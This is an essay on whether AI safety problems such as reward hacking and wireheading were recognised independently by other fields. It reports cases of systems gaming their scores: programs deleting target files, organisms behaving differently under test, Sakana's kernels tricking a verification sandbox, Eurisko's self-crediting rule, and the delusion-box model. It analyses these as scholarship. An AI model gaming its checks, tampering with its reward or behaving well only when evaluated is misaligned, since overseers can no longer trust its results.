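# Independent recognition of AI safety problems by separate research communities

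## What counts as recognizing the same problem twice?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether minor or catastrophic. The researchers who work on it under that name are the AI safety community. People with different aims, in fields including computer graphics, statistics, industrial psychology and monetary economics, noticed several of the same problems before that community did, or independently of it.

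In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred simulated creatures for speed, and some grew tall and fell over instead of walking, because falling made them move fast. Sims changed the simulation so that falling was not rewarded, then continued his work. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described systems that score well in ways their designers didn't intend. They thought this might be a deep and general problem, likely to become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex.

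It is hard to say whether Sims and Amodei recognized the same problem, but the answer affects how much credit is due for stating a problem first. If researchers keep noticing a problem independently, the first person to state it seems to have made a replaceable contribution, because someone else would have stated it perhaps a year or two later. This matters to anyone deciding whether to fund work that states problems or only work that solves them. The opposing argument is that Sims noticed a fault in his own simulation. He did not claim that optimizers in general exploit the gap between what designers ask for and what they want, or that this could end in disaster. On that view, the general claim may have been hard to replace, even though many programmers were familiar with the nuisance behind it.

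### The five problems

The dispute arises in five problems. Sims's creatures are an example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective but fails to do what its designer intended. When the system is trained or selected using a reward or fitness score, as Sims's creatures were, this is usually called reward hacking.

An agent wireheads when it obtains high reward by altering the reward signal, or its own perception of that signal, instead of doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its camera. The word comes from science fiction about people who run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains.

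Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained to read X-rays from one hospital may be less accurate on X-rays from another, where the machines and patients differ, and its output may not show the drop in accuracy.

"Oversight" refers to two problems that are easy to confuse. In human oversight, people monitor an automated system and are responsible for correcting it or taking over, which is hard to do after watching it work without incident for hours. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good judgments of its work are too expensive or too difficult to make often, which even an alert and willing supervisor can face.

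A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about, as exam marks do for learning or clicks do for a reader's satisfaction. Problems arise when people or machines pursue the proxy for its own sake.

Proxy failure, reward hacking and wireheading overlap. A reward is a proxy for what the designer wants, so reward hacking is one way for a proxy to fail, and many authors treat wireheading as an extreme form of reward hacking. The number of discoverers therefore depends on how broadly the problem is described. Half a dozen disciplines found that measures go wrong under pressure, but considerably fewer found the narrower problem of a learning agent tampering with the channel that carries its reward.

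### Multiples and singletons

Sociologists debated repeated discovery long before anyone asked about it in AI. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), the telephone (Bell and Gray), and sunspots (four astronomers, all in 1611). Ogburn and Thomas answered their title question with a qualified yes. They argued that once an invention's preconditions are in place, such as boats and steam engines for the steamboat, the invention becomes inevitable and does not depend on any single inventor.

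In a note to their list, Ogburn and Thomas wrote that the most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. They counted both Kant and Laplace for the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system condensed from a cloud, even though Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino in 1571 and Harvey in 1616 had contributed such different things. Yet they kept the principle of hydrostatics, with Archimedes and Simon Stevin as its independent discoverers, although Stevin lived some eighteen centuries later and could read Archimedes in print.

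The subject takes its terms from *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) by Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University. He called a discovery that two or more people make independently a multiple, and one that happens only once a singleton. Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), although most people would take singletons to be the normal case. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. A discovery can appear to be a singleton because once it is widely known, nobody has a reason to make it again. Merton also argued that scientists' anxiety about priority suggests they expect a rival to make the same discovery, so that singletons are really multiples that someone forestalled. The historian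 of science John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

Hardly anything could count against the hypothesis. A multiple (a discovery made independently by several people) confirms it, and a singleton (a discovery made by only one) can be explained as a discovery that others would have made given more time. The historical record would look the same whether a discovery truly depended on one person or a rival was about to make it.

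Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described discoveries as inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If twenty researchers each had a one in ten chance of success, we would expect two discoverers, and we would expect the same number from two thousand researchers who each had a one in a thousand chance. With only ten researchers, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 percent, in the first case and 1 − 0.999¹⁰, about 1 percent, in the second. The record shows two discoverers in both cases, so the number of discoverers alone can't establish how likely the discovery would have been in a smaller field. Merton concluded that funding only one team per problem, to avoid duplication,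 may remove the conditions that made the discovery look inevitable.

He also argued that when two people make the same discovery, neither is necessarily superfluous. Many discoveries are published but go unnoticed until someone else makes them again, and repetition raises the chance that anyone hears of them. Although a graphics researcher saw a gamed objective in 1994, the people building learning systems twenty years later may not have known about it, so a fresh statement of the problem could still have been useful.

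In his account of genius, Merton thought that others would eventually rediscover what a great scientist had found, but that it would take a whole group of them, of varying talent, to do what the one had done. Their rediscoveries could come late and in pieces. If nobody had written a general account of AI hazards, researchers might well have published partial accounts in separate journals, with nobody in a position to connect them.

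### How alike is alike?

All of this assumes that we can tell when two discoveries are the same. Merton returned to that question in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, where he ranked how closely earlier ideas resemble later ones. Rediscovery is the closest match, where the later idea is identical to the earlier one or serves the same function. In an anticipation, the earlier statement overlaps with the later one, but the earlier author did not draw the same implications. In an adumbration, the earlier statement only vaguely foreshadows the later idea, and the earlier author followed up almost none of its implications.

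Merton accompanied this scale with a warning about adumbrationism, his name for the deliberate search for earlier versions of every new idea, which at its extreme treats the faintest resemblance as identity. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead on the point: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." An adumbrationist would credit the discovery of specification gaming to whoever first told the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat.

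The habit is hard to avoid because the later idea teaches readers what to look for. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani describes a related mistake, in which people line up the steps that led to a discovery, see how neatly they fit, and conclude that the discovery was "in the air". Nobody can rerun history to check, and hindsight gives significance to events that had none when they happened. Pievani accepts that some discoveries are more likely than others, much as bats and some birds separately evolved echolocation because both had to find their way in the dark, but he objects to concluding that a likely discovery was bound to happen.

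The conservation of energy is one of the best-known multiple discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas's list gives five names for it, with dates from 1843 to 1847. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn examined twelve pioneers and found that no two of them had said the same thing. Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz stated something like the general law. Carnot and three others worked out that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, and Faraday and a few more wrote of one indestructible force that shows itself in many forms. Kuhn concluded that the parts of the theory emerged in this period, that physicists put them together soon afterwards, and that only someone who already has the theory can see that all twelve were dealing with one aspect of nature.

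The pioneers' independence has also been questioned. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper criticizing *Energy Conservation* for a July 2026 conference of historians of science in Edinburgh, widens the group from twelve to twenty. It argues that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work, and that Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845, in particular, were much better known than historians had thought. A conference abstract is thin support for such a broad claim. If the claim holds up, though, a textbook case of independent discovery was not very independent and, by Kuhn's reading, was not a single discovery either.

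Kuhn later extended the argument to discovery in general. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he described discovery as a process that starts when someone notices something in nature that contradicts what they expected, continues as people explore the anomaly, and ends only when theory has changed so that the anomaly is expected. His example was oxygen, which has at least three claimed discoverers. Priestley collected the gas but took it for ordinary air with less phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time thought burning bodies gave off. Lavoisier came to see it as a distinct gas and rebuilt the theory of combustion around it. Who discovered oxygen therefore depends on which part of the process one means. A programmer who sees a creature topple, patches the simulator and thinks no more about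 it has completed only the first step of Kuhn's process.

The economist Don Patinkin argued for a stricter rule in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983). Under his rule, a scientist deserves credit for a discovery only if it belongs to the central message of the work, meaning what the author mainly wanted to tell readers. His test case was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, which explained how an economy can settle into lasting unemployment. Many economists believed that Michał Kalecki in Poland and a group in Stockholm had independently developed the same theory. Patinkin rejected both claims because the passages that resemble Keynes were not part of the central message of either Kalecki's or the Stockholm group's work.

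*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, a paper on multiple discovery in economics, calls Patinkin's study pathbreaking but objects that its emphasis on the central message neglects the established sociological theory of knowledge. The objection is understandable, because an author's emphasis is a good guide to who deserves credit for an idea but a poorer guide to whether the idea was available. An attentive reader may need only an aside, and the same author may make that aside the main point of the next paper. Passing mentions by twenty people are therefore some evidence of replaceability, although weaker evidence than extended arguments by two.

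### Three tests and three levels

For every case, we should therefore ask whether the discoverers were separate, whether they found the same problem, and whether that problem was a main point of their work.

Separateness is a matter of degree. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of each other, but Pievani points out that both had read Malthus on population. Citations, shared teachers and shared conferences are the evidence to look for, and the discoverers' own recollections deserve some suspicion. Merton mentions a biography that calls the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority but also prints a letter in which he claims to have anticipated a rival by five or six years. The direction of influence also matters. Sims noticed gamed objectives before there was an AI safety literature, so his case shows that someone could recognize the problem without it. If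 a safety researcher read Sims before describing the same problem, the later description is not an independent rediscovery, but Sims's observation is still evidence.

One can judge whether two problems are the same by using Merton's scale and also checking whether a remedy for one would help with the other. Sims's remedy was specific to creatures that topple and does nothing for a program that finds a different loophole, which suggests that he and Amodei were working on problems of different breadth. Anyone applying this test also has to settle on a description of the problem beforehand, because a loose enough description will make any two papers seem to describe the same problem.

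Titles, opening pages and the topics an author returns to show whether a problem is central to the work. Given the objection to Patinkin, a case that fails this test still counts, but for less.

Recognition of a problem varies in breadth so often in AI safety that the differences need names. Local recognition is seeing a fault in one's own system. The person may understand the fault perfectly and fix it the same afternoon. In Pievani's example from chemistry, Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and he worked out that a film of dried collodion was responsible. He left this first piece of safety glass in a cupboard until he had a reason to take it out again for the car market.

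General recognition means seeing a class of faults with common causes, which gives people a reason to expect another instance in a system that nobody has built yet. An economist who argues that any statistic will mislead once officials use it to guide their decisions has recognized the problem in this general sense.

Catastrophic recognition is seeing that the class could cause vast or irreversible harm as systems grow more capable. Unlike the other two levels, it requires predicting that the fault will persist or worsen as systems improve, rather than be removed by better engineering. A person can reach it without going through the lower levels, since someone who has never debugged a misbehaving program can get there by argument alone. A hundred programmers who each patched a gamed score are therefore good evidence that somebody would have noticed the fault in any case, but much weaker evidence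 that one of them would have gone on to recognize that it could be catastrophic.

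## What did evolutionary computation know about gamed objectives?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science in which programs breed solutions to a problem. An engineer who wants a legged robot to walk starts with a population of random controllers and writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each controller's performance, for example by the distance the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm runs every controller, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and replaces the rest with copies of them. It makes small random changes to the copies and sometimes combines parts of two controllers. Then it repeats the process with the new population. Sims kept 300 creatures at a time, let the best fifth survive each round, and ran for up to 100 generations, so one run could try about 24,000 creatures.

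An evolutionary algorithm selects candidates to breed only by their score, so a creature that walks at one metre per second and one that topples at the same speed rank equally. The random changes don't favour the behaviour the engineer intended either, so which kind appears first depends largely on how common it is among the possible designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the field's own collection of such cases by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive toward a light. The textbook design drives each wheel from the light sensor on the opposite side and needs finely balanced settings. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. Watson and Ficici worked out that an enormous share of the possible settings produces spinning, while only a tiny fraction produces the textbook design.

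Spinning was a fair answer to their problem, but the same arithmetic favours unfair ones. Suppose that one random body in 1,000 falls over in a way that scores well and one in 100,000 walks. Then 24,000 random draws would contain 24 fallers on average, but would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing a walker. In a real run, only the first bodies are independent draws, and the descendants of the early high scorers soon fill the population.

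### Creatures that fell and programs that passed

Sims scored his land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Some tall creatures did well by falling over, which converted the potential energy of their height into speed, and some of these added a somersault to keep going. To prevent this, Sims first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that tall bodies had already fallen before scoring began.

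His 1994 paper gives this one short paragraph, as a practical condition for getting creatures to walk. Other details look like similar fixes. He measured swimmers by their greatest distance from the start, so that going in circles earned nothing, and gave more weight to the last part of the trial, so that a single push at the beginning wasn't enough. He never connects these details in a general remark about fitness functions.

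Sims made a stronger claim about the simulated physics. He wrote that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", and he called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming highlights that sentence. Sims was predicting what would happen in simulators nobody had yet built, so he had recognized that the problem extended beyond his own simulator, at least when the fault was in the physics and not in the goal.

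Sims did not explain in his 1994 paper how he came to be so sure. He described only a method of calculating motion that adjusts its steps to keep errors down. According to Lehman and colleagues, an early version of the simulator instead used Euler's method, a simple technique that accumulates errors when things move fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, gained energy from the errors, and shot through the water. Others knocked two corners of their bodies together and triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air. The failures survive in a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which Sims describes on his page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* as outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

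GenProg, a system from 2009, uses evolution to repair software. It breeds variants of a faulty program and scores each by how many of the user's tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a variant that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. A test that also checked whether the output held the same numbers as the input would have caught this. In another project, the fitness function limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

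In the related experiment with the deleted files, the fitness function compared each program's output with the ideal output, stored in text files, and rewarded a small difference. After several generations, many programs suddenly scored perfectly, though manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the test code gave perfect scores to that program and its peers. Unlike the sorting program, which exploited a gap in the tests, the deleting program changed the scoring system itself, which is close to wireheading.

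Lehman and colleagues say tightening the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually solved all these cases. The sorting and sleeping stories come from a three-page conference piece published in 2013 by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, so they are recollections rather than results from an experiment on gaming. For people who repair software, a program that games its tests is mainly evidence that the tests are too weak.

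### Organisms that played dead and circuits that used the room

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources. The programs that copied themselves fastest spread, so there was no fitness function to misstate. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and the benefits from tasks interfered with this, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

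Replication rates stayed level for a time and then began to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test because they seemed not to replicate at all, then replicated quickly once back in the population. Ofria changed the test to supply the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the running population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

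Sims had measured something slightly different from walking, whereas Ofria measured what he intended, but in a test environment that the organisms' code could distinguish from the one that mattered. A filter that removes anything showing a trait during a test spares anything that shows it only elsewhere, so this behavior can evolve without any intention to deceive, given variation and enough generations. Of the early cases, this is the closest to the worry that an AI system could behave well only during evaluation. Ofria was studying mutation and treated the episode as an obstacle to that research.

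Researchers who evolved electronic hardware put their surprises at the centre of their papers. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that the circuit could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on the manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, so they must have been influencing it through subtle electromagnetic coupling. His score had never included a requirement that the circuit work at other temperatures or on other chips of the same model.

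Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's evolved radio of 2002 is a purer case of specification gaming. They selected circuits for producing an oscillating signal, and some of the successful ones worked as radio receivers that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. A score based on the output could not distinguish a signal the circuit had generated from one it had received. Bird and Layzell presented this as evidence that evolving systems can acquire new sensors. Thompson's title describes his circuit as "entwined with physics". All three researchers were mainly interested in how much evolution could use beyond what was in the circuit diagram, and the danger of an incomplete specification was at most a side issue. Lehman and colleagues likewise put Thompson's circuit among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and they leave out the radio.

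### How the stories travelled

The organizers of the collection requested anecdotes through the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes representing the work of over 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, including Sims, Ofria and Weimer. The collection appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Two of its four categories concern gaming. One covers misspecified fitness functions, and the other covers what Lehman and colleagues call unintended debugging, where evolved solutions exploit faults in the simulator or the hardware. The remaining two categories cover solutions that were better than anyone expected and solutions that resemble biology.

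Until then, they say, most of these stories had spread by word of mouth, as jokes in research groups and comic relief in talks, while in their work researchers treated the events as "mere obstacles to be overcome". They give three reasons. Surprise is subjective and fits poorly in a scientific paper, the surprises usually had nothing to do with the question under study, and journals expect papers to describe only the experiments that worked. Sims's paper fits the third reason well, since it describes a careful integrator but doesn't mention the twitching swimmers.

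But they also write that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", and their own references show that this is too strong. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The evolved programs applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a landing with no strain on aircraft or pilot. Feldt published on the project in 1998 and later proposed using evolution to find software bugs and clarify users' requirements. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. A standard geological measure gave high scores to chaotic piles of rock that an expert immediately rejected. The title of their 1999 paper, *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*,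 made a general statement about fitness functions seventeen years before *Concrete Problems*. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a 2001 paper that rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs, lists among its purposes a warning about the deficiencies of off-the-shelf physics engines.

A small, scattered published literature on gamed objectives concluded that if an optimizer reliably finds the faults in a specification, people can use it to look for them. Feldt and Schoenauer saw much the same mechanism that later worried safety researchers and recommended it as a tool.

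We can't tell from the collection how often gaming happened, because the organizers asked for good stories and picked the best, and the stories rest on the memories of the people who told them. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners as a next step. Someone in the field thought the stories worth collecting well before *Concrete Problems*. In their acknowledgements, Lehman and colleagues trace the idea to a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski made in the digital evolution laboratory at Michigan State University more than a decade before the paper.

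The discussion at the end of the collection, by contrast, draws on AI safety research. It cites *Concrete Problems* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and presents its misspecified fitness functions as further examples of problems that safety researchers had already named. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, draws on that research even more openly, using the 2016 list of problems as his outline and discussing them from the standpoint of evolution. His chapter is therefore not an independent statement of the problem, though it is good evidence about his own field. He says that reward hacking is familiar to most practitioners and that nearly all of them have encountered it, but that its prevalence and importance may be "under-appreciated and understudied".

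Lehman's explanation is that the trouble happens before the experiment officially begins. A researcher tries an intuitive fitness function, gets an absurd result, patches the function, and perhaps gets a different absurd result and patches it again. Each failure looks like the researcher's own mistake, so it stays out of the paper. It also does little harm, because most evolutionary robotics takes place in bare simulated rooms with nothing to break, where a gamed objective wastes only some time and computation. Lehman argues that the problem should be taken seriously because several rounds of trial and error would be unacceptable when evolved systems leave those rooms for offices with people in them.

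### The same fault with language models

Within six years of that chapter's publication, evolutionary methods had begun using large language models as a source of variation. These models can propose changes to a program that are far more likely to be useful than random ones, and the rest of the evolutionary loop can stay the same.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary optimization to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the ordinary versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Clark recounted in *Import AI 401* (2025) that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number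 of cases. Sakana admitted this in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that described evolutionary optimization with language models as powerful but able to "trick the verification sandbox". The company's technical report, with Robert Lange as corresponding author, included a section presenting the kernels as a verified dataset.

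The report had used KernelBench, a set of tests for machine-written kernels. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes the kinds of cheating its developers had seen. Some programs call ready-made library functions where the task was to write a kernel, and some contain a proper kernel but never run it. Others do nothing, and pass if the memory from which the evaluation code reads the answer still holds a correct one from an earlier calculation. Much the same weakness had given perfect scores to systems related to GenProg when the target files vanished. In both cases the test code relied on something outside the program under test and never confirmed that the program had done the work.

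Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the evolutionary loop to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing files, that rewrites its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used a score on a coding benchmark instead. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and builds it into a new version of itself. The new version joins an archive from which later parents are drawn. After 80 rounds, the score on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent.

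Zhang and colleagues' key assumption is that an agent with a better benchmark score is a better programmer, and so better at modifying its own code. They warn that changes optimized only for the benchmark might introduce behaviour at odds with human intentions, and that the loop could amplify this over successive generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They also tested the best agent from each of two benchmarks on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent. An agent that had learned only the quirks of one benchmark should not have improved on the other, so these results are some evidence that the scores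 reflect more than gaming, though they don't rule out partial gaming. Zhang and colleagues also report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but this doesn't rule out gaming either, since a program can game a test without being harmful or malicious.

In that system, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems, such as Hyperagents, make the procedure for self-modification editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. That may be a better proxy than the agent's own score, but it is still a proxy, and the more of itself a system can rewrite, the more ways it has to raise the score without improving anything else.

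### Had the anecdotes helped?

Evolutionary computation has a discouraging record of preventing gamed objectives. In 2008, Peter Krcah built on Sims's work and bred creatures to jump. He scored them on the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some grew into motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. They scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. In a 2015 experiment, Jeff Clune, who helped organize the collection, and two colleagues wanted simulated animals to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the food and reversed whatever had happened last. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced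 researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results in new simulations.

These examples are biased toward failure, because a researcher who remembers Sims and adds a settling period to the simulation has no failure to report. Knowing the anecdotes could have prevented many gamed objectives without leaving a record. The knowledge shows in how people diagnose suspicious results. The collection recommends distrusting the fitness function, looking at the winning solutions, and thinking like an adversary. Krcah followed this approach when he looked at what his creatures were doing, as did whoever read the programs with perfect scores. Sakana's announcement came seven years after the preprint, and its kernels were examined by a stranger on Twitter rather than by someone inside the company.

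The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that the field had absorbed some of the lesson by May 2025. Clune and Lange, both among its senior authors, treated a misleading benchmark as a hazard to plan for. But when the paper warns that optimizing for a benchmark could produce misaligned behaviour, it cites Bostrom, from the safety literature, even though evolutionary computation had thirty years of its own examples by then. NIST, the American standards institute, now writes that researchers "have long known" that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. That is fair for evolutionary computation if "known" includes what researchers shared as jokes at conferences.

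### Separate, similar and central?

The early cases were clearly independent of AI safety research. Sims, Thompson, Feldt and Schoenauer all published in the 1990s, so a 2016 paper could not have influenced their results. They were not entirely independent of one another, since researchers in the field attended the same conferences and exchanged stories, and Krcah was extending Sims's work. That matters less here than it would for a theory, because researchers can encounter a loophole through their own algorithms without having read about one. Work from 2018 onward is not independent, since it cites the safety literature it resembles.

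How similar the problems seem depends on the paper. The other remedies were as narrow as Sims's. A better sorting test, for example, would not have caught Ofria's organisms. Inspecting the winners would have helped in nearly every case, including Sakana's, which suggests that the problems belong to one class. Feldt and Schoenauer recognized something close to that class in print. In Merton's terms this was an anticipation, because they concluded that engineers had gained a debugger.

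Most of the remaining cases fail Patinkin's test because bad objectives were not the paper's central message. The falling creatures take up one paragraph of a paper about animation, and the organisms that played dead were a nuisance in a study of mutation. Thompson's paper and the paper on the evolved radio are about surprising circuits. Only Schoenauer's group put the faulty fitness function in the title.

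Local recognition was therefore routine in evolutionary computation, and general recognition had appeared in print by 1999. None of the early cases shows catastrophic recognition. Lehman's remark about bare simulated rooms probably explains why, since researchers who risked losing at most an afternoon's work had little reason to ask what a gamed objective would do in a system they could not switch off and patch.

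## Did agent theorists find wireheading without a safety motive?

The program that deleted its own target files did so through a random change, which selection kept because it produced a perfect score. Agent theorists study systems that predict the effects of their actions and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Such an agent could work out that its reward reaches it through a channel and plan to alter that channel, without ever having done so by accident.

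Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a wireheading agent mathematically in 2011, in a paper that cites nobody from AI safety. If they did so without thinking about safety, wireheading would be a good example of a problem that someone would have stated even without the safety community. The missing citations don't settle this, because the safety community had been writing about wireheading for ten years, and a paper with an open safety motive appeared in the same conference volume as theirs.

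### Rats that never reached the food

Olds and Milner (1954), working in a psychology laboratory at McGill University, observed wireheading in rats. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, they reported that rats would keep pressing a lever that only delivered a pulse of current to the brain. James Olds had been aiming for a different region, but the electrode missed in one rat. That rat kept returning to the corner of the box where he had shocked it. In his own account, quoted in Thompson (1999), *James Olds*, Olds said he at first took this for curiosity. He then starved the rat for a day, put it in a T-shaped maze with food in both arms, and gave it the current halfway down the right arm. The rat stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

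To measure the effect, Olds and Milner let each rat press a lever for three hours with the current on and then for half an hour with it off. They called the reward's control over the animal "extreme" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*). *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported rates of up to 7,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. To reach the lever, well-fed rats crossed a floor that shocked their feet, and they put up with more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would bear for a meal. The effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a good deal when they had the lever all day.

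Someone else would probably have discovered rewarding brain stimulation fairly soon. In an early attempt to sample the rat's brain at random, 36 of 76 electrode positions were rewarding, and a group at Yale doing similar work had already found places where animals avoided stimulation. But Olds was arguing with psychologists who held that all reward is relief from some drive, such as hunger, and he drew conclusions only about brains, not about how to design something that learns. His rat experiments are therefore at most what Merton called an adumbration, a faint anticipation, of the problem in machines.

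### A heuristic that signed other rules' work

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University, searched for new concepts in fields from set theory to naval war games. It used heuristics (rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try to generalize it") and could create new ones. Each item in the program had a score called Worth, with a maximum of 1,000, and a record of who or what had created it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how the Worth of one weapon in a war game fell from 500 to 100 as the program gained experience.

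One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that he and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made the rule so good. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. This is wireheading by the usual definition, because the rule raised its score by falsifying the records that determined it.

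Lenat called it a "generic type of finessing" and explained that Eurisko's rules could read and change all of the program's code, including any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually put a small part of the program where no rule could modify it. That would also stop other rules from doing the same thing by other means, so it is a broader remedy than Sims's settling period for falling creatures. Still, the episode takes up one paragraph of a 38-page paper, next to a second "bug" in which a heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the machine had made. That heuristic was one of the first the program selected for deletion.

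Lenat accepted gaming when it was useful to him. In the war game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crewmen to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crewmen and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and did not reduce the ship's ability to fight. Lenat conceded that these were loopholes and no use to a real navy, but he had entered the program in a tournament and wanted to win. Like Feldt and Schoenauer later, he saw a use for a search that finds loopholes.

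### The delusion box

The formal version starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the environment's length as a program, so simpler environments get more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gives theorists a precise model of a reward maximizer whose reasoning has no flaws.

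In the usual set-up the agent stands outside its environment and cannot interfere with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, dropped that assumption. Their agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to any history h of actions and observations. A horizon function w says how much each future step counts, and a prior ρ gives the probability of each observation o. The value of a history is then

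v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

which means the weighted utility now, plus the expected value of continuing with the best available action a. The delusion box is a function d that sits between the world and the agent. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). At first d changes nothing, but each action of the agent includes a new program for d, so the agent can make itself see whatever it likes.

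For a reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward contained in the latest observation, and the agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the existence of such a box and expects an average reward of r̄ from acting without the box if it exists. Trying the box is worth at least P. Acting without it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), where Ring and Orseau assume, in its favour, that it would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. Trying the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄).

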